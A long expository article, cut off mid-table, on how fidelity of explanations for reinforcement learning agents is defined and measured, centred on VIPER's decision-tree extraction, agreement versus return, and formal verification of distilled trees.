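# Fidelity in explainable reinforcement learning: how it is defined and measured, and why white-box models score higher

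## What it means for an agent to follow its explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Agents trained this way have outplayed people at Go, chess and poker. Most of them store what they have learned in a neural network, and a person reading the network's numbers can tell almost nothing about what the agent will do or why. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain the agent's behavior through a decision tree, a highlighted image, a diagram or a few sentences. The field has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

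Fidelity is the extent to which an agent's behaviour follows its explanation. Many papers call it "faithfulness", and Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, found no clear distinction between the two words in the literature.

### The agent and its policy

In the mid-1990s, Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained a neural network to run the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. Craven (1996) then tried to explain the network in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*.

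At every step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*. For the elevator, the state has 31 features, including which hall buttons passengers have pressed, how long ago they pressed them, and where the other cars are. The agent then chooses an *action*, either to stop or to continue. It then receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Here the reward is a penalty, the sum of the passengers' squared waiting times, so one person who waits two minutes adds more to the penalty than two people who wait one minute each.

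The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

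Many agents choose actions using an *action-value function*, or Q function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The elevator network has two outputs, Q(stop) and Q(continue), and the agent takes whichever action has the higher value. The wider the gap between the two values, the more the choice matters, and when they are nearly equal, either action will do.

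With only a handful of states, one could write all of this in a table and read it. But waiting times and car positions vary continuously, so the table would need infinitely many rows, and a neural network approximates it instead. The elevator network, tiny by present standards, has 47 input units, 20 hidden units and 2 outputs, which makes 980 connection weights if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Anyone can print the weights, but no single one stands for "somebody has waited too long". Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, so the effect of any one weight on the final choice depends on the others.

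### Three families of method

A *white-box model* is a readable policy that the agent uses directly to choose its actions. The usual example is a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the state in which every chain of answers ends in an action. The agent has no other policy, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the rules the agent follows.

*Post-hoc* methods leave the trained agent unchanged and produce the explanation separately. The explanation is often a *surrogate policy*, a readable policy fitted to imitate the agent, but it can also be an image with the important regions highlighted, or a sentence. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even when a surrogate performs well and matches the agent closely, the reader sees an approximation and not the original policy.

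In a *hybrid*, a readable part and a neural network together choose the agent's actions. Some of the hierarchical agents in Saulières's survey are close to hybrids. A planner lays out a sequence of named steps that a person can read, and a separately learned policy carries out each step. If that policy is a neural network, the person can understand the plan but not how the policy carries it out.

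Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

Explanations also differ in reach. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, a *local* one accounts for a single action in a single state. A decision tree can serve as both, since the path from the first question down to one action is a local explanation of that action. LIME, a method that first became popular for explaining classifiers, is local only. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets out, it looks for a simple model g that minimises

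$$L(f, g, w) + \Omega(g),$$

where f is the opaque model, w marks out a neighbourhood around one input, L is the lack of fidelity inside that neighbourhood, and Ω is the complexity of g. Good fidelity there is no evidence about the agent's behaviour further away.

### Counting agreements

For an explanation that is itself a policy, the basic measure is a count. Take N states, look up the action that the explanation gives in each, look up the agent's action, and compute the share of matches:

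$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_E(s_i) = \pi_A(s_i)\right]$$

Here π_E is the explanation, π_A is the agent, and the bracket is worth 1 when the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. This is *action agreement*. Suppose somebody explains an elevator agent with the rule "stop if a passenger at the next floor has waited more than 30 seconds, otherwise continue", and checks it in ten states:

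| State | Longest wait at the next floor | Action under the rule | Agent's action | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | continue | continue | yes |
| 2 | 5 s | continue | continue | yes |
| 3 | 12 s | continue | continue | yes |
| 4 | 18 s | continue | continue | yes |
| 5 | 25 s | continue | stop | no |
| 6 | 28 s | continue | continue | yes |
| 7 | 35 s | stop | stop | yes |
| 8 | 41 s | stop | continue | no |
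| 9 | 50 s | stop | stop | yes |
| 10 | 70 s | stop | stop | yes |

Eight matches out of ten give F = 0.8. (That is less impressive than it looks. The empty rule "always continue" would score 0.6 on the same states.)

Fidelity was in use as a measure before explainable reinforcement learning. From the late 1980s, researchers working on rule extraction tried to turn trained neural networks into if-then rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave four criteria for this work: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) describes how people usually measure them. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer, and accuracy is the percentage on which the rules give the correct answer. Rules are consistent if repeated training sessions produce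 rule sets that classify the test examples alike. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility carry over to agents fairly easily, but accuracy does not, because states are not labelled with correct actions. Its nearest equivalent is expected return. Fidelity and performance can also conflict, since a faithful copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes.

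A single percentage can leave out a lot about how closely an explanation follows a model. In a 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks that find the points in a DNA sequence where cells cut out superfluous material. The rules from their better method agreed with the networks on 93% of the training examples. The probability of agreement was 0.95 when the network was right but only 0.31 when it was wrong. Despite the high overall agreement, the rules would have been poorly suited to finding the network's errors.

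In Craven's elevator experiment, by contrast, the formula made the explanation look worse than it was, because it gives near-ties the same weight as clear-cut decisions. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours, recorded 16,623 state-action pairs, and fitted a decision tree with only four question nodes. On new recordings, the tree agreed with the network in 89.4% of states under the traffic pattern used to fit it, and in 90.8% and 91.9% under two other patterns. Most of the disagreements were in states where the network's values for Q(stop) and Q(continue) were almost equal, so either action was about as good by the network's own estimate. In clear-cut decisions, the tree nearly always matched the network.

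### Which states to count

A classifier has a fixed test set, but an agent's actions affect which states come next, so the measured fidelity of its explanation depends on whose states are counted. The table above counts each state once. If the agent spent half of its time in states 5 and 8, agreement over that time would be 0.5.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, describes three ways to choose the states on which to score an explanation. The first is to run the agent and use the states it visits. The second is to run the surrogate in the agent's place and use the states the surrogate visits, which will differ because each mismatch in action leads to a slightly different situation and the differences build up. The third is to pick states of special interest, such as those with a large effect on the return. The three scores will generally disagree.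 Bewley calls the agent's own *state distribution* (how often each state occurs when the agent runs) the obvious default for anyone who wants to understand that agent. This seems right, though rare states may be the ones people worry about. For example, in *xSRL* (2024), a safety-oriented method that draws an agent's behaviour as a graph, action agreement for one agent dropped to 42.8% when an adversary attacked it.

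Some explanations don't yield an action to compare with the agent's. A highlighted image, for example, only marks certain regions as important. The common substitute is a *removal test*, which deletes or alters what the explanation marks as important and measures how much the agent's behavior changes. These scores are harder to trust than a count of matches. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tried four of these tests on decision trees trained on simple images. The explanations were read directly from the trees, so every score should have been perfect, but the best one was 30% off. Part of that gap may come from the explanations themselves, since a tree shows for certain which pixels it tested but not how much weight each deserves, and the study had to choose a formula for the weights. Even so, a low score on a removal test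 can come from a flaw in the test rather than in the explanation.

### Convincing or true

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is true of the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) mainly called for researchers to separate plausibility from faithfulness, after finding that many papers on language models conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

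Suppose a text generator for the elevator has learned from sentences that people wrote about sensible elevator decisions. After one stop it produces the sentence "The car stopped at floor six because the passenger there had waited longest," which satisfies the building manager. But suppose the network that controls the elevator gives almost no weight to waiting times and stops wherever no other car is near. In ordinary traffic the two conditions usually occur together, since people wait longest on floors that are far from every car. The explanation is therefore false even though it fits what the manager sees every day. To find this out, someone would have to station a second car at floor five while the passenger on six keeps waiting, and see the first car pass floor six without stopping.

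Milani and colleagues warn that this kind of method, in which a generator learns from explanations that people supplied, may raise trust in the agent that has no basis in how the agent decides. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and want no human judgement in faithfulness tests. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether an explanation helps its users requires separate tests.

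### The same actions for different reasons

We can turn the manager's sentence into a rule, "stop at the floor with the longest wait", and score it by the formula on a week of ordinary traffic. It might well match the agent in 95 states out of 100. That score would be correct even though the rule gives the wrong reason for the agent's choices. A high agreement score is evidence that the explanation and the agent act alike on the states tested, but not that they do so for the same reasons.

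This problem can arise in practice. *CGXplain* (2023), a paper on extracting rules from neural networks, points out that when input features are correlated, even a high-fidelity surrogate may have learned from different variables than the network it copies. Inferring reasons from actions therefore requires a further premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The elevator rule is a counterexample to this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, but they found that much of the literature they surveyed relies on it, mostly without stating it.

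Matching actions are stronger evidence that two policies act for the same reasons when the test states are more varied and unusual. If the policies gave the same action in every conceivable state, including odd ones with a second car parked at floor five, they would have to depend on the same variables, although they might still arrive at the action by different steps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds on this idea in defining faithfulness for language models. Under its definition, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer predicts the model's answer to an altered question with and without the explanation, and faithfulness is measured by how much the explanation improves accuracy.

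That is still a test of behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes acting consistently with stated reasoning from acting because of it, in robot controllers that write out their reasoning before they move. It derives consistency checks between the written steps and the action, and shows that a controller whose reasoning produces its actions must pass them all. But a controller that passes them all may still have moved for some other reason.

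White-box models seem to avoid this difficulty because the explanation and the agent are the same object, so they agree 100% of the time by construction. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly treats built-in explanations as having full fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many neural networks that assigns a weight to each part of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. The objection is stronger for attention than for a small tree, because the rest of a large network can use the attention weights in any way, whereas the questions in a tree policy are its entire computation. Hybrids fall between these two cases, so the objection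 is still relevant to them.

### Whether fidelity comes first

Some authors treat fidelity as the main requirement for an explanation. *xSRL* equates higher fidelity with a better explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a weaker claim, calling closeness to the agent's true policy "a key quantitative metric". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies fidelity as the main property for judging whether an explanation method is correct.

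The most careful versions of the claim depend on what the explanation is for. Zhou calls fidelity "a key criterion" if the aim is to understand a trained network, but says it should be dropped as a criterion if the aim is to replace the network with readable rules. Bewley applies the same condition to agents. Someone who will keep running the black box and wants to know what it does should maximise some form of fidelity, but if they plan to replace it with a decision tree, they should care how well the tree performs, since resembling the old network has no value in itself.

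Surveys of the field tend not to rank fidelity above other criteria. Milani and colleagues list it alongside performance, relevancy (whether the explanation gives a particular audience any insight) and cognitive load (how much mental effort the explanation takes to use). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) groups it with comprehensibility and preferability as a user-centred criterion, which is odd because fidelity can be computed without any users.

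Fidelity alone does not make an explanation useful. A tree with a million nodes might copy an agent perfectly but be too large for anyone to understand. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a subtler failure in text classifiers made of two parts, a selector that picks out some of the words and a predictor that sees only those words. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector can also convey the answer through the pattern of its selection, for instance by marking words near the beginning for one verdict and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern alone, without the words. For one model, on film reviews, this classifier predicted the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct,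 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pattern therefore carried information about the verdict, though this does not prove that the predictor used it. If it did, a reader who studied the selected words would have a faithful explanation and still misunderstand the decision.

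## VIPER: a decision tree copied from a neural network

VIPER is an algorithm that copies a trained neural network into a decision tree. The tree is a white-box model if it replaces the network, and a surrogate if the network stays in use and people read the tree to understand the network.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER to produce controllers with safety properties that a computer could prove. Such proofs were slow or infeasible for neural networks. A decision tree is easier to check because it divides the states into boxes and gives one action for each box. But good trees were hard to train. On cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, a method that trained a tree by trial and error scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes. Neural networks master the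 task easily, so VIPER trains a network first and then copies it into a tree.

### Why plain copying fails

The obvious way to copy a network is to run it, record its action in every state it visits, and fit a tree to the record. But when the tree runs on its own, its first wrong action leads to a state that the network would have avoided. The record contains nothing like that state, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess and may take it even further from the recorded states.

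*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage from a copy's errors. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Over an episode of T steps, the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because an error at any step may spoil all the steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, the maximum penalty for the whole episode.

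Their remedy is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). The copy runs, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the copy reached, and these state-action pairs are added to the training data for the next copy. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the copy's own errors lead to. If ε is now the error rate on the copy's own states, the copy earns at most uTε less reward than the expert, where u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if recovery is impossible, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

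*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares plain copying with DAgger on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by copying networks into lists of if-then rules at six levels of detail. With plain copying, more detailed rules agreed with the network more often on states the network itself visited, but the craft crashed at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 for the least detailed rules to 155 for the most detailed.

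### The loop, step by step

VIPER adds one step to DAgger. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there, whatever the tree did.
3. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
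4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to the cost of the worst possible mistake there.
5. Fit a new tree to the drawn set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

Step 4 is the addition, and the network's Q function makes it possible. Write π_A for the network's policy, π_E for the tree's, and Q_A for the network's action values. The loss in state s is

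$$\ell(s) = Q_A(s, \pi_A(s)) - Q_A(s, \pi_E(s)).$$

This is the return lost if the tree chooses the action in s and the network chooses all the later ones. The loss is zero if the tree's action is the same as the network's, or equally good. Plain agreement counts every mismatch as 1, however little it affects the return.

Added up over an episode, these losses give exactly the return that the tree gives up. To see why, start with an episode that the network plays throughout, then let the tree choose the first action. The expected return falls by the loss in the first state. Now let the tree choose the second action too, and the return falls further by the loss in the state that the tree has reached. Once the tree chooses all T actions, the total fall is

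$$\mathbb{E}[G(\pi_A)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\pi_E)] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_E}\left[\ell(s_t)\right],$$

where the states are the ones that the tree visits and rewards count equally at every step. A tree that minimises this loss on its own states therefore maximises return. It may disagree with the network as often as it likes, so long as the disagreements are cheap.

CART cannot minimise ℓ directly, so VIPER approximates it by sampling states according to the weight

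$$w(s) = Q_A(s, \pi_A(s)) - \min_a Q_A(s, a).$$

An elevator network might have two actions, stopping and continuing. If their values in one state are −10 and −10.5, the weight is 0.5. If their values in another state are −10 and −60, the weight is 50. VIPER draws the second state a hundred times as often, so a small tree will use its few questions to get that state right. The weight equals the value lost by a mistake when there are only two actions, but when there are more, it treats every mistake in a state as if it were the worst one.

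VIPER departs from its theory in two other ways. When a network outputs action probabilities and has no Q function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the action's value. Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on lost return for a version of the method, but that version needs a kind of learner that does not exist for decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

### Ninety per cent agreement and no reward

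Bastani and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which the policy with higher agreement earns a lower return. The problem can be any size, but the version used here has 19 positions in a row, numbered −9 to 9, and episodes of at most 30 steps. The agent starts at 0 and can move left, right or down. Moving down works only at position −8, where it leads to a prize of 30. Position 9 holds a prize of 29.5, and position −9 holds nothing. At either end of the row, the only available move is to exit, which ends the episode. Trying an unavailable move also ends it.

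The network plays perfectly. It walks left to −8, moves down and collects 30. It would also head for −8 from position 8, since it has time for the 17-step trip. Suppose we can choose between only two copies, one that always moves left and one that always moves right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 10 | 10 |
| Steps that depart from the network's choice | 1 | 9 |
| Action agreement | 90% | 10% |
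| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Sum of the losses ℓ | 30 | 0.5 |

The left-moving copy makes the same choices as the network until it reaches −8, where it moves left instead of down. That one mistake loses the whole prize. The right-moving copy departs from the network's choice at every position from 0 to 8. The first eight departures lose nothing, because the network could still turn round and collect 30 if it took over. The ninth, from 8 to 9, puts the larger prize out of reach and reduces the reward by 0.5.

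Choosing by agreement would therefore select the copy that earns nothing. The theorem behind the example holds for a row of any length. As the row gets longer, the share of steps on which the left-moving copy disagrees with the original shrinks toward zero, but the copy still earns nothing. The right-moving copy disagrees on nearly all of its steps and earns nearly all of the reward.

The problem is contrived, since a tree with four leaves would copy the network perfectly if the choice were not limited to two policies. It is also better evidence for the loss ℓ than for the weight w. The worst action at every position from −8 to 8 ends the episode with no reward, so all 17 positions have a weight of 30 and step 4 would draw them equally often. Multiplying each mismatch by its weight gives a total of 30 for the left-moving copy and 270 for the right-moving one, which again ranks the two copies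 in the wrong order.

### Trees for Pong and cart-pole

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the score over 21 rounds runs from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues copied a deep Q-network, a network that learns action values from the screen image, and it won every round. The trees received a short list of numbers instead of the image, mainly the position and velocity of the ball and of the player's paddle. The smallest trees that reached a given score had these sizes, counting both questions and leaves as nodes:

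| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with plain DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The saving is probably due to the weighting, since the two methods otherwise collect and label data in the same way.

On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right, a tree with three nodes (one question and two actions) earned the full score of 200. On the harder half-cheetah task, which simulates a running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

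VIPER has done worse in later comparisons. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that VIPER's trees matched the network on cart-pole but scored 164 on LunarLander, where the network scored 283. On DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the trees scored 0.55 and the network 0.97. Much of such a gap may be due to the inputs the tree receives. When Garrido-Merchán ran VIPER on a DoorKey task with each object's coordinates as inputs, the trees had a median of 387 leaves and scored about 0.5. When the inputs instead described relations, such as whether the agent was facing the door, trees with a median of 14 leaves matched the network's score of 0.97.

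Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree always wins at Atari Pong, because they had no model of how the game moves from one state to the next. They checked the tree's robustness instead, meaning how far every input can shift before the chosen action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states. For comparison, they used Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, to check a network on the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and did not finish within an hour for the fifth. This network was a new one trained on a short list of numbers like the tree's, not the one that the tree had copied.

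For a simpler Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, they did have the dynamics. A 31-node tree had played this game perfectly in 50 trial episodes. They wrote "the ball never gets past the paddle" as a logical formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples. Z3 found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Either adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses.

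The cart-pole results are narrower. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system settles back to its resting point after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They had to train a new tree to copy a classical controller, and they proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the resting point.

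### The conflict between fidelity and accuracy

VIPER's experiments evaluate a tree by its return and size. These measures suit a tree that will replace the network, since Zhou would judge extracted rules by fidelity only if the rules are meant to explain the network. Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong, because correcting its answer raises accuracy but lowers fidelity. Completely faithful rules repeat all the network's mistakes, so they are exactly as accurate as the network. Rules that are 95% accurate must disagree with a 90% accurate network on at least 5% of examples.

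Several researchers have found that extracted rules did better on new examples than the networks they came from. When the rules are meant to explain the network, outperforming it is a bad sign, because they hide its faults.

Bewley argues that the conflict is sharper for agents than for classifiers. Two classifiers that are nearly always correct must agree on most inputs, but an agent can often earn the same return in many ways, so a tree may match the network's return and still behave quite differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pole with smooth, finely graded pushes and held it almost vertical. The tree meant to replace it had only a few force levels, and it kept the pole up by switching rapidly between strong pushes while the pole rocked from side to side. The tree would be a badly misleading account of how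 the network balances the pole.

Garrido-Merchán's work gives a clear example of Zhou's conflict in reinforcement learning. On a small key-and-door task, the method copies the network into a list of rules, then edits the rules, keeping an edit only if it raises the return. When the network's training was stopped early, the edited rules reached the best possible return in all 15 runs, but editing raised their rate of disagreement with the network from 29.2% to 31.5%.

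### Fidelity on whose states

A tree's fidelity score means something different for each of Bewley's three choices of states. A low score on the states the network visits means that the tree misdescribes what the network ordinarily does. A high score on the states the tree itself visits means that the tree keeps doing what the network would do, even after its own errors. A score on selected states, such as near-collisions, covers only those states.

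The first two scores can differ widely. Suppose a tree matches the network in 98% of the network's states. Each mismatch takes the tree off the network's usual path permanently, and off that path it matches the network only half the time. After 50 steps, the chance that the tree is still on the path is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Averaged over those 50 steps, it is on the path about 64% of the time, so its fidelity on its own states is roughly 0.64 × 0.98 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 81%. In a longer episode, fidelity on the tree's own states would fall closer to 50%, while fidelity on the network's states would stay at 98%.

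In real tasks, mistakes often do less harm than this because the policy can recover from them. Garrido-Merchán found that plain copying did almost as well as DAgger on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, and attributed this to small errors largely correcting themselves in that task.

Bewley classes VIPER as a method that trains for fidelity on the tree's states. More exactly, its data combine the states the network visited in the first round with those visited by every tree since, and step 4 favours states where mistakes do more harm. This suits a tree that will replace the network, but it is a doubtful choice for a tree meant to explain the network, because a small tree has few questions and uses some of them on states the network never reaches.

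### How well agreement predicts performance

Bewley gives two pieces of evidence that agreement and performance don't always rise together. The first is from Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), who copied a network that plays a Mario game into a soft decision tree, a tree whose questions have graded answers instead of yes or no. They trained the tree to match the network on states the network visited. By Bewley's account, the tree's average reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and going from depth 6 to depth 7, which doubled the tree's size, brought no gain. This is suggestive, but without the agreement score at each depth it is hard to tell whether agreement kept rising after the reward levelled off or stopped rising too. Coppens and colleagues also wanted to understand the network rather than replace it, so by Bewley's own argument the reward was the wrong thing to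 measure.

The second comes from *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020), which fitted trees to cars in a traffic simulator. Eleven cars drove round tracks with junctions, choosing among five levels of acceleration. The trees copied two hand-written controllers. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, which a fitted tree could in principle reproduce exactly, and the other could not be written as a finite tree. Bewley and colleagues grew a very large tree for each controller, pruned it in stages, and measured its accuracy on unseen data and how often cars crashed or traffic jammed when the tree was in control.

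Bewley reports in his later paper that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest had an accuracy above 99.9%. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees with fewer leaves change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. But the factor of two could easily be luck, because there were few failures. Over 100 episodes, the trees averaged one or two failures when they copied the first controller and three or four when they copied the second.

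More recent results also show that higher agreement doesn't always mean better performance. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one readable copy of an Atari agent agreed with it 82.9% of the time but played badly, while another agreed only 54.7% of the time but played better than the original. On DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists matched the network in about 91% of states, and trees with the same inputs matched it in about 99%. The rule lists and trees did equally well on larger and smaller grids that neither had seen.

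Although neither agreement nor return can be used to measure the other, the two may still be related. On LunarLander, the rules' agreement never rose much above 78%, and their return also stayed below the network's.

### The same tree as explanation and as replacement

The fidelity of a VIPER tree depends on whether the tree chooses the actions or only explains the network that does. If the 769-node tree for Pong plays the game, following its questions down to a leaf always gives the agent's action, even for a state that has never occurred. If the deep Q-network plays instead, the same path gives a prediction that may be wrong. The main evidence for the prediction is that both players score 21, which many different policies could do. The tree also cannot show how the network gets from an image to an action, because its input does not include the image.

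The network's mistakes also matter differently depending on whether the tree is meant to replace the network or explain it. Suppose the network acts badly in one corner of the screen and the tree happens to act well there. This makes the tree a better replacement but a misleading explanation, because someone reading it would wrongly conclude that the network is safe in that corner.

Some later papers make clear whether the tree is meant to replace the network or explain it. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to teams of agents and scored the trees by how well they performed, because they meant to deploy the trees instead of the networks. They also limited the trees to a depth of six so that people could read them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the DAgger loop to build a surrogate tree that supplies a description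 of the agent's behaviour, while the agent continues to make the decisions. The tree's own return therefore doesn't matter, and the relevant measure is its fidelity on the agent's states.

### Carrying a proof back to the network

Bewley criticises VIPER for analysing the tree to prove properties of the network. This seems unfair to Bastani and colleagues, who state their results as properties of the trees. But a reader could easily assume that the results also hold for the network, and their own example shows why that doesn't follow. The starting position that defeated the tree in the simpler Pong did not defeat the network, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults of its own, and the proof that the repaired tree never loses does not help them find out.

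A proof could carry over if the tree and the network agreed often enough. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked out how often that is. They trained networks to steer a team of five drones on a grid, copied each drone's policy into a tree with about 1,800 questions, and used a program called a model checker to compute the chance of a collision. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of states. If a tree and a network start from the same state, they stay together until their first disagreement, so the chance of a bad event can differ by at most the chance that they ever disagree. This gives

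$$p_A \leq p_E + H\varepsilon,$$

where p_E is the probability computed for the trees, p_A is the probability for the networks, H is the length of the episode and ε is the rate of disagreement. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound says nothing at all. To bring the term down to one percentage point, the trees would have to match the networks in 99.995% of states.

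Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated episodes. Drones collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% computed for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where a collision was near, which helps explain why the rates were similar. The chance of capturing every target in time differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. The simulation is good evidence about the networks, but it is ordinary testing and would have given the same collision rate without the trees.

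The bound is so loose because it assumes that any disagreement could do the most harm possible. Garrido-Merchán computed the exact effect of each disagreement in the key-and-door task, which has only 16,944 reachable states. The rules disagreed with fully trained networks about 5% of the time. A worst-case bound based only on this rate allows returns to differ by almost 1,000, though the best possible return is below 1. Weighting each disagreement by its effect on return, as VIPER's loss does, gave 0.073, which was the true difference. This calculation requires a complete list of states and exact knowledge of how each leads to the next, and neither is available for larger tasks.

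Proving properties of the network directly is still difficult. Reluplex's running times are eight years old, and verification research has grown quickly since, but in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) still describe the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to using them. The sure way to make a proof about a tree apply to the agent is to let the tree choose the agent's actions. This loses no return on cart-pole but, going by the scores in *DiPRL*, would lose about two fifths of it on LunarLander.

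## Surrogates scored on agreement in StarCraft II and Atari games

Bastani and colleagues judged VIPER's trees mainly by return. Other researchers have fitted surrogates to match the network and scored them on how closely they matched its action values and, in later work, its actions.

### Error in predicted values

In the same year as VIPER, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, copied deep Q-networks for three tasks. These were cart-pole, Mountain Car (a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill) and Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between pipes. They wanted a tree that reproduced the network's action values as well as its choices, so they measured fidelity as the error in predicted Q-values:

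$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_A(s_i,a_i) - Q_E(s_i,a_i)\right|$$

Here Q_A is the network's value, Q_E is the tree's, and MAE stands for mean absolute error.

A Linear Model U-Tree is a decision tree in which each leaf holds a linear formula for the action value instead of a single number, so it needs far fewer leaves. On cart-pole, the standard CART algorithm produced a tree with about 55,500 leaves, while the Linear Model U-Tree had a smaller error with about 660. That is still too many formulas to read, but a person can follow a single path through the tree. To play, the surrogate takes the action with the highest predicted value.

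Liu and colleagues compared it with CART and with M5, an older algorithm that can put either constants or formulas in its leaves. All the trees in this table learned from the same records:

| Surrogate | Mountain Car: error | Score | Cart-pole: error | Score | Flappy Bird: error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.284 | −157 | 15.97 | 101 | 0.018 | 79 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | −200 | 25.74 | 66 | 0.027 | 42 |
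| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | −179 | 19.06 | 50 | 0.016 | 78 |
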